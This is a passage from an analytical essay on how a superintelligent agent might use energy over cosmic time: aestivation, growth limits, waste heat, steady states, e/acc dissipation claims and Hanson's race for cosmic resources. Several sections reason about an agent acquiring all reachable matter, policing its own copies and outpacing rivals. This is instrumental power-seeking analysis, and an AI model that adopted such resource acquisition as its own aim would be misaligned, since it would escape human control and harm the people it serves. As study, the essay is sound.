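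Bennett, Hanson and Riedel conclude that an agent has reason to delay computing only after it controls all the matter it can reach, well enough to stop heat from leaking out, and has used up every imbalance within that matter. Our universe, with hot stars shining into cold space, is far from this state. They add that the argument applies to any activity that consumes negentropy, such as rearranging galaxies as works of art.

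Sandberg confirmed by email that the rebuttal, *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, summarised the original argument fairly. The rebuttal appeared in *Foundations of Physics*, and Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković do not appear to have published a reply.

### A colder sky makes matter more valuable

As the universe cools, an insulated rock becomes warmer than its surroundings, and an agent can run an engine on the difference. If the sky stayed at one temperature, a rock at that temperature would remain useless as fuel. Matter that can't be used as fuel today will therefore have some value later, but only to an agent that has kept the matter's heat from escaping.

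Inert matter is also useful as insulation. An agent could wall off a region of space, trapping the background radiation inside, and pump entropy into that radiation instead of into the open sky. Because the agent would still control the radiation, it could recover the heat later. Bennett, Hanson and Riedel point out that the agent could keep building such containers for as long as it could find matter for the walls. The falling temperature of the sky is therefore another reason to take control of as much matter as possible, besides its value as fuel.

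The containers would have to be enormous. Sandberg and colleagues calculated, for a different purpose, that a graphene balloon around a galaxy the size of the Milky Way would weigh 1.8 million solar masses. Even if the balloon could hold the radiation in, fully converting only about 3,400 solar masses of fuel would produce enough waste heat to double the temperature inside. Containers would let an agent do more before it has to wait, but not nearly enough to use up a galaxy's fuel.

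Both sides of the dispute therefore support early expansion. In the original argument, the agent needs to collect fuel before it recedes out of reach. In the rebuttal, the agent also needs to stop that fuel from uselessly warming the present sky. Bennett, Hanson and Riedel joke that some powerful civilisation might have put most of the universe's mass into an inert form, dark matter, to save it for later.

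### How much to do now

The rebuttal removes the reason for staying idle, but under its own formula the agent still does most of its computing later. In the example, the sky cools only by half, and the agent erases 0.14 units before waiting and 1.61 afterwards. The real sky will cool by a factor of about 10³⁰. For a very cold sky, N is nearly proportional to T_R/T, so the later amount becomes vastly larger while the early amount stays the same. An agent that wants as much computation as possible would use its spare negentropy now and still save nearly all its energy.

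The later share may not be so large. Bennett, Hanson and Riedel doubt that waiting would still bring a benefit in a more realistic model of the universe. Heat passes more slowly into thinner radiation, no insulation is perfect, and atoms have a finite size. A block that slowly leaks heat cools along with the sky and ends up yielding almost nothing.

Leakage also weakens the claim that an agent loses nothing by using fuel early. To recover the heat from fuel it burns today, the agent must contain that heat for hundreds of billions of years, while unburnt fuel needs no such container. In practice, an agent would have good reason to leave most of its fuel unburnt, much as Sandberg and colleagues advise.

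In the blog post *Aliens Need Not Wait To Be Active*, Hanson instead advises running slowly but starting soon. Friction falls as a computer takes more time over each step, but errors build up in the meantime. A step that takes time τ therefore produces entropy of roughly a/τ + bτ, where a measures friction and b the rate of errors. This is lowest at τ = √(a/b). An agent with limited hardware that sleeps first has less time left and may have to run faster than this. The loss would be tiny for an agent with 10³³ years of work ahead, but serious for one that expected its machines to fail within a few trillion years.

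Hanson also gives defence as a reason to stay active, since an agent has to notice an attack before it can respond. A sleeping agent could leave defence to guards, but it would have to give them enough energy and authority to fight for its whole territory, and trust them to keep its goal while it slept.

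## Stopping growth and living at a steady state

An agent that expands or waits for a colder universe is trying to do more in total. It could instead fix its energy use and live on what it already has. Several writers expect intelligent systems to end up this way, either by choice or because growth destroys those that don't stop. Their argument starts from the fact that nothing can grow by a fixed percentage a year for very long.

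### How soon exponential growth has to end

Humanity uses about 2 × 10¹³ watts of power. If that grew by 2.3 per cent a year, it would rise about tenfold every century and match the Sun's output, 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, in about 1,300 years. The physicist Tom Murphy popularised this calculation on his blog Do the Math. He began from 12 terawatts and found that demand would equal all the sunlight reaching the Earth after 400 years, the Sun's output after 1,350 and the combined output of all the stars in the Milky Way after about 2,450. UC San Diego Today reports his later version, which begins from 18 terawatts and reaches the Sun's output only about 50 years sooner.

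An agent could not meet the date for the Milky Way, because the galaxy is about 100,000 light years across and nothing can travel more than 2,450 light years in 2,450 years. If a sphere expands at the speed of light for t years, its volume is proportional to t³ and grows by a fraction 3/t each year. This growth rate falls below 2.3 per cent after 130 years and to 0.0003 per cent after a million. Suppose an agent used all the Sun's light, then spread outwards at the speed of light while its demand kept growing at 2.3 per cent a year. Near the Sun, there is roughly one star for every 250 cubic light years. Even if every star were as bright as the Sun, demand would exceed supply in less than 700 years.

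Bostrom notes that growth would be even slower for part of the expansion because the Milky Way is a flat disc. Once the frontier is wider than the disc is thick, the volume inside the frontier grows only as t².

Better technology would not help for long. If the agent learned to do the same work with a millionth of the energy, it would gain only 600 more years of growth. Landauer's limit eventually stops such improvements for ordinary computers, and reversible computers can save more energy only by running more slowly.

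Murphy called his own assumptions "deeply flawed" because he wanted to show that they lead to an absurd result. The result is absurd because he assumed that growth continues at a fixed percentage. An agent whose frontier moves at a steady speed can keep adding matter for billions of years while its percentage growth rate falls towards zero. We would need a different argument to show that it would stop growing altogether.

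### Waste heat on a planet

A planet imposes a much nearer limit. Nearly all the energy that people or machines use ends up as heat, and a planet can lose heat only by radiating it into space. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, calculated the resulting warming as

ΔT/T₀ = [1 + 4Q/(S(1 − A))]^(1/4) − 1

Here T₀ is the original surface temperature, Q is the waste heat per square metre, S is the sunlight arriving at the top of the atmosphere, and A is the fraction of that sunlight the planet reflects. For the Earth, T₀ is 288 kelvin, S is 1,360 watts per square metre and A is about 0.3. Waste heat now adds only 0.04 watts per square metre, while the greenhouse gases people have emitted add 2.7.

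Balbi and Lingam chose two danger points: rapid warming of about 6 kelvin, which might cause biodiversity to collapse worldwide, and warming of about 42 kelvin, at which the planet could begin to lose its water. The times below follow from their formula and today's energy use.

| Warming | Waste heat needed, in watts per square metre | Time at 1% growth | Time at 2.3% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 kelvin | about 20 | 630 years | 270 years |
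| 42 kelvin | about 170 | 840 years | 370 years |

They also calculated the most power a civilisation could use without making its planet uninhabitable, and put it at 0.85 to 0.9 on the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by energy use. This must be too low, because 0.9 means 10¹⁵ watts, or about 2 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, which is less than greenhouse gases already add. Their formula gives about 1.17 if sunlight is entered in watts per square metre, but it gives their published range if sunlight is entered as a multiple of what the Earth receives. According to the temperature formula, the Earth would lose its water at roughly 9 × 10¹⁶ watts, or 1.1 on the scale.

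Solar power eases the problem but does not remove it. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, call it thermodynamically safe because it only redirects heat that was arriving anyway. But dark panels also absorb light that the ground and clouds would have reflected. Balbi and Lingam calculate that perfectly black panels add about 0.3 watts of new heat for each watt they collect. At 2.3 per cent growth, using such panels postpones the limit by about 50 years.

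Zhu and Zhu argue that if computing keeps growing exponentially, the Earth's capacity to shed heat will become the main bottleneck within decades. They give no figure for the limit, and Balbi and Lingam's figures suggest it would take longer to reach. For waste heat to warm the planet by 6 kelvin in 50 years, humanity's total energy use would have to grow by about 13 per cent every year. Computing's energy use could grow that fast for a while, but it would have to make up nearly all of the world's energy use before the total grew at that rate.

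Zhu and Zhu reject halting growth because they argue that static equilibrium means death for a complex system. They confuse thermodynamic equilibrium with a steady state. A system in thermodynamic equilibrium has no free energy left, whereas a system in a steady state keeps taking in free energy and giving off heat at a constant rate. An adult animal, for example, has stopped growing but is still alive.

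Balbi and Lingam see three main outcomes for a civilisation that reaches the waste-heat limit: it dies out, it stops growing, or it moves its energy use into space. The last would be easy for a superintelligent agent. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that turning Mercury into solar collectors would take 31 years. Waste heat is therefore a good reason for such an agent to leave its planet, and a reason to stop growing only if the agent has to stay there.

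### Slower growth or collapse

Haqq-Misra and Baum (2009) proposed in *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* that we see no galactic civilisations because exponential growth is unsustainable everywhere. A civilisation that uses resources faster than its surroundings produce them will run short. Its growth then slows or it collapses, and either way it may never fill the galaxy.

Their evidence comes from human societies. They cite Easter Island as a place where people used up their resources and their numbers crashed, and the !Kung San of the Kalahari as an intelligent people whose population never grew exponentially. They also point out that the world's population growth is slowing. The Easter Island case has weakened since then, because geneticists who published ancient genomes from the island in 2024 found no sign of a crash before Europeans arrived.

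*The Grass of the Universe* (2024) takes the proposal to mean that any lasting civilisation will keep its economy steady or shrink it, but Haqq-Misra and Baum also allow for civilisations that grow slowly and even settle other stars. This is the proposal's main weakness, because slow growth would still fill the galaxy. A frontier moving at a thousandth of the speed of light would cross the Milky Way in 100 million years. Halfway through, the settled area would be growing by only 4 parts in 100 million a year, a rate economists would not normally call unsustainable. To leave most of the galaxy empty after five billion years, the frontier would have to average less than about 6 kilometres per second, which is slower than neighbouring stars usually drift past each other.

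Collapse is no easier to rely on. A shortage at home does not exhaust the resources of a colony at another star, so every colony would have to fail separately. Haqq-Misra and Baum mention that this could happen if populations in the interior keep growing exponentially while the speed of light limits how fast the frontier can expand. Colonies that compete and multiply freely face this danger, but a single agent that controls how much its parts consume can avoid it.

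### Burnout or awakening

Wong and Bartlett (2022), in *Asymptotic burnout and homeostatic awakening*, offer a more specific reason for collapse. They build on research by Luís Bettencourt and colleagues, who found that many properties of cities, including wages, patents and crime, grow faster than population. These properties vary as Nᵝ, where N is the population and β is about 1.2, so doubling a city's population multiplies them by about 2.3.

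If output pays for further growth, a large population grows at a rate roughly proportional to Nᵝ. For any β above 1, this equation gives an infinite population, with infinite demand for energy, after a finite time. The city can escape only through a major innovation that resets the conditions of its growth. The time until it needs the next one is proportional to

1/N^(β − 1)

With β at 1.2, the interval between required innovations halves each time the population grows 32-fold. Wong and Bartlett suggest that the internet is turning the world into a single city that follows the same law, and that artificial agents might raise β further because they can interact far more than people do. Eventually, innovations would be needed faster than anyone could produce them. They call the resulting collapse asymptotic burnout.

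They say that a civilisation with β between 1 and 2 could in theory survive forever if it met every deadline, because the intervals between deadlines add up to an infinite time. This is true if each cycle adds a fixed number of people. If each cycle doubles the population instead, the intervals shrink geometrically and add up to a finite time for any β above 1, so there is a final date. With β at 1.2, the total is less than eight times the first interval.

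The alternative to burnout is a homeostatic awakening, in which a civilisation sees where it is heading and puts stability and well-being ahead of growth. It must recognise the problem early enough to change course before it burns out. Wong and Bartlett give the example of Bhutan, whose government aims to maximise "Gross National Happiness" instead of economic output. They also cite the ban on ozone-destroying chemicals, the fall in nuclear warheads from more than 70,000 to fewer than 14,000, and the 1982 moratorium on whaling.

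These examples show that people can give up a particular harmful activity. In the last three, the economies involved kept growing, so those cases are poor evidence that a civilisation would give up growth itself. Wong and Bartlett acknowledge that they have no evidence yet for the hypothesis as a whole.

Jackson and Criado-Perez (2024), in *Why the Fermi paradox may not be well explained*, object most strongly to extending the pattern from cities to civilisations, because a pattern that holds at one level often fails at another. Even among cities, β varies. For crime in India it averages 0.87, which would not produce runaway growth. They also argue that the fallen cities Wong and Bartlett cite, such as Babylon and Angkor, were local failures whose people and knowledge passed to their neighbours. Governments can learn from such failures and act before the next crisis.

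The argument is weaker still when applied to a single artificial agent instead of a civilisation. A civilisation's runaway growth comes from contacts among many individuals, and nobody plans it. An agent that decides how many copies of itself to run could decline to run more. It might reach homeostasis without approaching a crisis, but only if doing so served its goal.

### Turning inward

The futurist John Smart expects advanced intelligence to keep developing while giving up outward growth. In *The transcension hypothesis* (2012), he proposes that every sufficiently advanced civilisation moves into "inner space", packing its computation into smaller and denser matter until it lives in something like a black hole. Dense computers have an advantage because signals between their parts travel shorter distances. Smart also suggests that black holes would be good places to harvest energy, travel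 forward in time and merge with other civilisations.

In *The Goodness of the Universe*, Smart (2021) expects nearly all civilisations to leave ordinary space as they mature, and he regards the rare ones that stay as developmental failures. His evidence is partly historical, since he says that the most complex networks on Earth have always moved towards smaller scales and greater density. The rest is an analogy with biology. Genetically identical twins develop in much the same way, and Smart thinks civilisations follow a similarly predictable course. He predicts that a civilisation's radio signals will reliably stop as it matures. He also predicts that astronomers will find fewer planets with signs of life in an inner ring of the galaxy, because the oldest civilisations there should already have left.

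The analogy with embryos is the weakest part of Smart's argument. Embryos develop reliably because natural selection removed the lineages that did not. For civilisations to inherit the same reliability, whole universes would have to reproduce and compete, and nobody has evidence that they do. Without that evidence, Smart has described an option that some agents might like but has given no reason why all of them would take it.

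An agent also has physical reasons to hesitate. The heat a dense computer produces grows with its volume, but the heat it can shed grows only with its surface area. Time runs more slowly near a black hole than far from it, so an agent there would see the distant future arrive sooner but would complete fewer steps of its own before the stars burned out. If it crossed the horizon, it could no longer send anything back.

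An agent that computes in a small space can still collect matter from a large one. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* describes a compromise in which a civilisation computes efficiently at home and sends out probes that need few resources. This would suit an inward-looking civilisation as well as a dormant one.

### Goals that favour stopping

Each of these proposals describes what civilisations in general would do. Whether a single agent would stop growing depends on how quickly extra resources lose their value to it, and diminishing returns alone are not enough to make it stop. For example, an agent that controls a galaxy of 10¹¹ stars might be able to expand to the 4.1 billion galaxies within reach, but at some risk of ending up with a single star.

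If the value of n stars is ln n, the galaxy is worth 25 and the whole region 47. The agent would accept almost a 47 per cent chance of disaster to expand, even though each new star adds less than the last. If the value is 1 − 1/n, the galaxy already gives the agent all but one part in 100 billion of the maximum possible, so it would refuse to expand at any greater risk than that. The agent's caution in the second case comes from the ceiling on value, or at least from returns that diminish much more steeply than a logarithm.

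Bostrom replies, as he does about the 32 paperclips, that even a satisfied agent may keep acquiring resources to make its success more certain. Small drawbacks and risks of acquiring more can outweigh the added certainty, but how soon they do depends on what the agent is protecting itself against.

Take an agent with a single goal, such as preserving its home world's records, that counts success as 1 and failure as 0. Each new site lowers its chance of success by a small fixed amount r, which covers the resources the site uses and the danger that a distant colony turns against the agent. Suppose first that the agent is guarding against accidents, and that each site holds a copy with an independent one-in-ten chance of being lost. With n sites, the chance of losing every copy is 10⁻ⁿ, so the nth site adds 9 × 10⁻ⁿ to the chance of success. The agent should stop expanding when the next site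 would add less than r.

Now suppose instead that the agent has a 1 per cent chance of having to fight a rival with 1,000 galaxies. If they fight, the agent's chance of losing equals the rival's share of their combined galaxies. If the agent has R galaxies, one more reduces its overall chance of losing by about 10/(1,000 + R)².

| Loss r from each new site or galaxy | Sites worth having against accidents | Galaxies worth having against a rival |
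|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 6 | about 2,200 |
| 10⁻¹² | 12 | about 3.2 million |
| 10⁻¹⁸ | 18 | about 3.2 billion |

Bostrom's reply justifies very little expansion as protection against accidents. Making each site a million times safer gives the agent a reason to build only six more. The same improvement against a rival justifies taking over a thousand times as many galaxies, because strength in a conflict depends on the total, and adding to it remains useful long after the first few backups. A satisfied agent that believed it was alone would probably stop at a handful of sites, but if it took rivals seriously, it might expand almost as far as an agent that could never have enough.

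*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* gives a simpler argument for backups. If V is the value of a civilisation's survival, p the chance of a catastrophe at home and c the value of the resources the backups use, then sending them is rational whenever pV is greater than c. c would be tiny, since a 10-kilogram probe travelling at 1 per cent of the speed of light has as much energy as humanity uses in about two seconds. But the condition assumes that the backups remove the whole danger and create no new one. It supports sending the first few backups but doesn't establish whether a millionth would be worth sending.

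Bostrom lists reasons why an agent without rivals might leave a technology undeveloped, and some would also apply to expansion. One of the agent's goals or an earlier promise might forbid it. The agent might also doubt its own stability and avoid creating anything that would make a later breakdown more dangerous.

### How long a steady state lasts

A steady state on a finite store is temporary. If the store holds energy E and the agent uses power P, it lasts for a time

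t = E/P

Feeding the Sun's mass into a non-spinning black hole would yield about 10⁴⁶ joules. An agent using energy at the rate of the Sun's present output could live on that for some 840 billion years. At humanity's present rate of 2 × 10¹³ watts, the energy would last 1.6 × 10²⁵ years, and the mass of 10¹¹ such stars would last 1.6 × 10³⁶ years, close to the time when protons may decay. If consumption instead began at humanity's present rate and grew by 1 per cent a year, the Sun's mass would be gone in about 5,400 years.

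The agent could last longer by keeping its rate of computing constant and letting its power fall as the universe cools. This works only until its radiator can no longer shed waste heat fast enough, the same problem Dyson's agent faced. Its power then stops falling, and its remaining time is again E/P. Dyson's solution, hibernation, would have the agent slowly decline rather than live at a steady state.

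Even an agent that seems content with what it has may have a strong reason to expand. Suppose its goal is to keep a garden, an archive or a population of happy people exactly as it is for as long as possible. This takes very little power, but by the same formula, twice the fuel lets the agent continue for twice as long, and its goal sets no limit on how long that should be. It would therefore have nearly as strong a reason to collect distant matter as an agent that wanted to compute as much as possible, and the same reason to do so before the galaxies recede out of reach. A steady state removes the motive to expand only if the agent also limits how much it values lasting longer, or heavily discounts the far future.

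### One expander among many

Sergey Popov argued in 2026 that civilisations will hand their largest decisions to AI, and that a rational AI will see little point in a galactic empire if the main motives are prestige and romance. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* replies that expansion can also serve survival or science, and that civilisations need not share the same values. Staying at home can explain why we see no signs of other civilisations only if nearly all of them choose it.

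Even a very strong tendency to stay at home would not be enough to keep every civilisation there if civilisations were common. If each has a 99 per cent chance of never expanding, the chance that a hundred independent civilisations all stay at home is 37 per cent. For a thousand, it is about 1 in 23,000. A single expanding civilisation could spread through the Milky Way in around ten million years, even with probes travelling at 1 per cent of the speed of light. The others would keep their own stars only if it chose to leave them alone, or if they could defend themselves with their limited resources.

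Like an aestivating agent, a steady-state agent would have to police its own copies, because a few that grew by 1 per cent a year would increase 20,000-fold in a thousand years. To stop strangers from growing as well, it would have to send watchers to distant stars before any rival arrived there. It could keep these watchers nearly inactive, as in Armstrong and Sandberg's plan to occupy galaxies only to keep others out.

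## Making entropy production itself the goal

A steady-state agent that holds back its fast-growing copies is working against natural selection, and some writers think it would be working against physics too. They argue that life and intelligence exist because they dissipate energy, turning free energy into waste heat, so advanced agents will, or at least should, dissipate energy faster and faster.

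Effective accelerationism, a movement that wants AI and other technology to develop as fast as possible, builds its philosophy on this argument. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Jezos and bayeslord (2022) describe life as matter that rearranged itself to extract energy from its surroundings. They write that "the universe exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy and converts it to more entropy. The movement aims to follow the "will of the universe" by "leaning into the thermodynamic bias towards futures with greater and smarter civilizations". Beff Jezos is a pseudonym of the physicist Guillaume Verdon, according to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*.

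The argument combines three claims that each need their own evidence. The first is a claim about physics, that dissipating systems tend to arise. The second is that competition favours the systems that dissipate most. The third is a claim about values, that intelligent agents ought to contribute to this dissipation.

### How dissipation can build structure

The claim about physics draws on the work of Jeremy England, who started from a relation that Gavin Crooks derived in 1999. It compares a process in surroundings at temperature T with the same process in reverse:

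P(forward)/P(reverse) = e^(Q/kT)

Q is the heat the forward process releases. A change that releases 10kT of heat is about 22,000 times as likely as its reverse.

England (2015), in *Dissipative adaptation in driven self-assembly*, used this relation to suggest how order could build up in matter that keeps receiving energy from light, shaking or an electric field. The energy can push a group of particles over a barrier into a new arrangement. If that energy then escapes as heat, the particles no longer have enough to go back. Arrangements that absorb and shed energy well therefore leave the most lasting changes, and the matter gradually comes to look adapted to its energy source. In one experiment England cites, 40 metal beads in oil under a high voltage tended to form branching chains, which dissipated energy faster than the random arrangement they started from.

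England called this dissipative adaptation and presented it as a hypothesis to test one system at a time. He warned that "we cannot generally assume that dissipation rates must always increase over time". A strong source of energy can shatter a structure instead of building one, and systems close to equilibrium settle into the state that produces entropy most slowly.

The phrase "exponentially favors" overstates the result, because the exponential in Crooks's relation compares the probability of a process only with that of its own reverse. To compare two possible futures, England also has to include how easily the system can reach each one, which may matter more than how much energy each dissipates.

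*The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, a detailed critique of the movement's physics, points out that England's theory requires an outside source of energy, which the universe as a whole lacks. It also questions whether life dissipates much extra energy even on a planet. The Earth would turn sunlight into heat even without life, and lifeless Mercury receives roughly as much sunlight in total.

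*Towards Pragmatist Thermodynamics* describes Eric Chaisson's theory that the flow of free energy per unit of mass has risen over cosmic history. A human body, for example, uses over a watt per kilogram, compared with about 0.0002 for the Sun. But the Sun's total output is about 20 trillion times humanity's power use, so a system with a high flow per kilogram may still contribute little to total dissipation.

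Irwin (2026) defends the stronger claim in *The Energy Dissipation Model of the Evolutionary Imperative*, attributing complexity to "nature's imperative to dissipate energy as thoroughly and efficiently as possible". He combines the second law with the principle of least action, which he takes to mean that differences in energy even out as quickly and completely as possible. In its standard form, that principle determines the path between fixed start and end points over a fixed time, so it cannot determine how soon free energy runs out. The second law does not set a speed either. Most of the hydrogen left over from the Big Bang has still not fused after 13.8 billion years, although fusing it would release an enormous amount of free energy.

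### When competition rewards spending

The claim about competition dates back at least to Lotka (1922), who argued in *Contribution to the Energetics of Evolution* that selection favours organisms that are good at capturing available energy and using it to preserve their species. If some energy is unused, organisms that can tap it will spread, and more energy will flow through living things as a whole. He concluded that "natural selection tends to make the energy flux through the system a maximum", within whatever limits the system faces. This became known as the maximum power principle. *Maximum power in evolution, ecology and economics* (2023) traces it back to Boltzmann, who wrote in 1886 that living things struggle for low entropy.

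Lotka used American farming as an example. If farmers could grow crops twice as fast and harvest two crops a year, the same fields would support twice as many people. The energy flowing through the people and their crops would double, although the amount of crop standing in the fields would stay the same.

Bettencourt, in *Maximum Power as a Physical Principle of Evolution*, says the idea "must be true because it follows from the laws of physics". Lotka was more careful, noting that selection can act only on the organisms that happen to appear, though he thought suitable ones probably would sooner or later. He was also writing about energy flow, and *The Entropy of Entropy* observes that his papers tend to ignore entropy production.

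His most important condition was that some energy must remain unused. Where the supply is limited, he wrote, "the advantage will go to that organism which is most efficient, most economical". An agent that has already gathered all the matter it can reach has such a limited supply.

High power and high efficiency usually conflict. In 1955 Howard Odum and Richard Pinkerton analysed simple machines whose rate of fuel use is proportional to 1 − η, where η is the efficiency. Useful power is proportional to η(1 − η), which is greatest when the machine wastes half its fuel. At 99 per cent efficiency, the machine delivers only 4 per cent of its maximum power, but it gets nearly twice as much work from each unit of fuel and makes the fuel last 50 times as long. An agent would choose the efficient setting if its fuel were secure, but it may have to choose power if rivals will take whatever fuel it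 leaves.

### Burning the cosmic commons

*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) models where a race for unclaimed resources could lead. In this model, independent colonies spread from star to star, and each star belongs to whoever lands first. Colonies differ in what they want and how they behave. Each colony builds up resources and then launches many probes, most of which are destroyed on the way.

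Suppose each colony at the frontier can launch enough probes for two to survive on average. Some colonies will instead launch fewer, faster probes, and their descendants will reach the next stars first. The frontier keeps speeding up until only one probe per colony survives on average. By then, a colony that spends resources on anything except reaching the next stars falls behind. Over a billion light years, a lineage that averages 89 per cent of the speed of light arrives 12 million years after one that averages 90 per cent.

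The same pressure makes tougher probes extremely valuable. If the danger per light year is constant and one probe in a trillion survives a flight, halving the danger raises the survival rate to one in a million, and halving it again raises it to one in a thousand. A colony would therefore use up to a million times as many resources per probe to get the first improvement.

This is the strongest case for the claim about competition, because even if nearly all of the first colonists preferred to build lasting civilisations, the few who preferred speed would end up at the frontier.

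But competition in this model selects for speed, and fast colonists may leave most of the available energy unused. Hanson compares them to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the thick trunks standing. Collecting all of a star's light would take too long, so his model predicts "large quiet regions with vast unused resources" behind the frontier. Slower colonists might later use what remained, but he left that possibility for future work. If the danger in flight is constant, the fastest colonists do best to keep growing at each star until their growth slows, rather than spend everything on arrival.

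The model also assumes many generations, because selection takes time. If one type of colony leaves 10 per cent more successful descendants than another in each generation, it gains only 33 per cent on its rival after three generations, but a factor of nearly 14,000 after 100. *Space races* makes this point about long-distance settlement, in which probes cross enormous distances in a few generations.

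### How a coordinated agent escapes the race

In a mailing-list post, Hanson (2003) wrote that nobody can take over evolution in the long run "short of a unified control over the universe". A single agent with no rivals in reach would have that kind of control. Hanson (2008) later said that our descendants' treatment of their environment will depend on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial period.

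*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, which sets out Verdon's theory, cites the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that selection raises a population's average fitness at a rate proportional to the variation in fitness. The essay uses the theorem to argue for free markets and against central control. But if every colony follows the same plan and copies it accurately, selection has almost no variation to act on. The agent can then choose how fast to expand by comparing the extra matter it would reach with the fuel it would burn, and save the remaining fuel.

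The agent would have to secure this unity before launch. In a 1998 exchange with the computer engineer Wei Dai, Hanson estimated that the resources needed to catch colonists who slip ahead of the frontier grow roughly exponentially with their lead. An agent that relied on chasing deserters could use more resources on the chase than it saved by expanding slowly.

Outside rivals would bring back some of the pressure. Dai suggested that coordinated regions might race only at their borders and leave their interiors almost untouched. A border zone 10 million light years deep contains only about 10 per cent of the volume of a spherical territory 300 million light years in radius. Hanson doubted that the interior would stay untouched for long, because each region would fear falling behind its neighbours. Even so, an agent preparing for a long conflict would have reason to keep a large reserve of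 fuel.

### From a tendency to a goal

Even if dissipating systems always arose and competition always favoured the fastest dissipators, an agent would still need a reason to want what these processes produce. Learning how it came to exist may change its predictions, and therefore its plans, but does not make entropy production part of its final goal. Similarly, natural selection produced humans by favouring those who left the most descendants, but people can understand this and still use contraception.

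*The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* raises a related problem. If physics forced agents to dissipate energy as fast as possible, nobody would have to urge them to do it, just as nobody has to urge a person falling from an aeroplane to obey gravity. If agents can choose, the tendency is too weak to determine their choice. A reader who commented on Verdon's essay imagined a doctor who refuses to treat a cancer patient because the universe wills her body to return its nutrients to the soil.

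The essay also changes its measure of success partway through. At first, life converts free energy into entropy. Later, civilisations convert free energy into "utility at grander and grander scales". These aims are very different, because an agent that wants utility should avoid producing entropy needlessly and try to get as much utility as it can from each unit it does produce.

An agent that wanted to produce as much entropy as possible would have little use for civilisation. Releasing heat produces entropy equal to the energy released divided by the temperature of whatever receives it. A kilogram of matter turned entirely into heat and released into today's sky produces about 3 × 10¹⁶ joules per kelvin. The same kilogram dropped into a black hole of a billion solar masses, whose temperature is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁷ kelvin, produces about 1.5 × 10³³. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*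 calculates that throwing bacteria's food into a black hole left by a dead star would produce more entropy than the bacteria ever could by multiplying. An entropy-maximising agent would do best to drop everything nearby, and finally itself, into the largest black holes.

Even an agent whose goal was to produce entropy would barely change the final total. If dark energy is constant, the entropy of the region inside the cosmic event horizon should approach the same maximum whatever the agent does. The agent could only make heat death come sooner, so its goal would have to favor producing entropy sooner rather than later.

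Verdon's best reply would be that rivals eliminate agents that refuse to compete, so any agent that wants to survive has to capture energy quickly. This is a reasonable argument, but it makes dissipation an instrumental goal. It applies only while there are rivals, and only as far as using energy faster helps against them. It also doesn't establish who would win. In the essay, Verdon writes that unconscious "zombie" intelligences would be at a disadvantage, but gives no evidence that consciousness helps an agent spread.

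### Keeping options open

A different theory connects intelligence with entropy and recommends nearly the opposite behaviour. Wissner-Gross and Freer (2013), in *Causal Entropic Forces*, proposed that intelligent systems move towards states from which many different futures are possible. They measured this variety with causal path entropy:

S_c = −k Σ P ln P

Here P is the probability of each path the system could follow from its present state up to a time τ, and the sum covers all such paths. (Their version uses an integral because the paths vary continuously.) They then simulated a force that pushes the system in the direction that increases S_c fastest.

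Under this force, a particle moved to the centre of its box, where it was farthest from the walls. A cart swung a hanging pole upright and balanced it, since an upright pole can easily move to any other angle. In another simulation, a disk too large to enter a tube knocked a smaller disk into it and freed a third disk trapped inside. Two disks in separate compartments pulled on a string together to bring an object within reach, without learning or reward.

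The researchers imposed this force in their simulations, as the science writer Philip Ball (2013) pointed out, so the results do not show that it exists in nature. They suggested that evolution might favour systems that behave this way, and Ball reported that they also hoped to use the principle in designing AI. In a comment on the paper, Kappen (2013) objected that the force is zero if time passes in discrete steps and the random noise is the same everywhere, because the path entropy is then the same from every starting point. In continuous time, the result depends on a reference quantity that Wissner-Gross and Freer did not specify. Researchers still use the measure, and *Entropically Driven Agents* (2025) cites work in which groups of agents that maximise it form spatial patterns.

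*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) treats open options as a means to other ends. Having more choices can help an agent achieve almost any goal, and the agent may also gain by reducing its competitors' choices. This reasoning is close to the argument for instrumental convergence and has the same limits.

An essay in Technology and Society conflates Wissner-Gross and Freer's theory with the goal of dissipation, describing intelligence as a way to "give the second law what it wants". Their own wording contributes to the confusion, because they describe their approach as maximising entropy production up to a future time. But they contrast it with "greedily maximizing instantaneous entropy production", and they calculate the variety of possible futures, not the free energy already lost through dissipation.

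A small example shows how much the two aims differ. An agent has four fuel cells to use over two periods. The sky has a temperature of 2 in the first period and 1 in the second, in arbitrary units. Each cell releases one unit of heat into the sky, so it produces half a unit of entropy if used in the first period and one unit if used in the second. The agent uses the cells one after another, and each can power any one of ten tasks, so with m cells left the agent can choose among 10ᵐ sequences of tasks.

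| Cells used in the first period | Entropy produced in the first period | Total entropy after using the rest in the second | Sequences still possible after the first period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 100 |
| 0 | 0 | 4 | 10,000 |

An agent that wants to dissipate energy as fast as possible uses all four cells immediately, while one that wants to keep its options open uses none. Waiting also produces the most entropy by the end of the second period, because the sky is colder by then. In a cooling universe, dissipating energy faster and producing more entropy in total can therefore require opposite actions.

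Keeping options open would also be a poor final goal. If more periods followed, an agent with this goal would keep postponing its heavy use of resources and never begin any of the 10,000 sequences. An agent that values its options for what they let it do will start using resources once a task is worth more than the options it would lose.

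## Leaving for, or creating, another universe

An agent in a universe with a true cosmological constant eventually runs out of options, no matter how long it preserves them. Tipler's infinite computation requires the universe to collapse, and Barrow and Hervik's endless power supply requires it to keep expanding unevenly. If neither happens, an agent could escape heat death only by getting itself, or something it values, into a new region of space where stars have yet to form.

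### Inflation that never ends

The idea that such regions exist comes from inflation, the theory that the very early universe expanded exponentially for a tiny fraction of a second. A field called the inflaton drove this expansion. Its energy density was enormously larger than that of dark energy today but, like dark energy's, hardly changed as space grew. The field then released its energy as a hot gas of particles, and ordinary cosmic history began.

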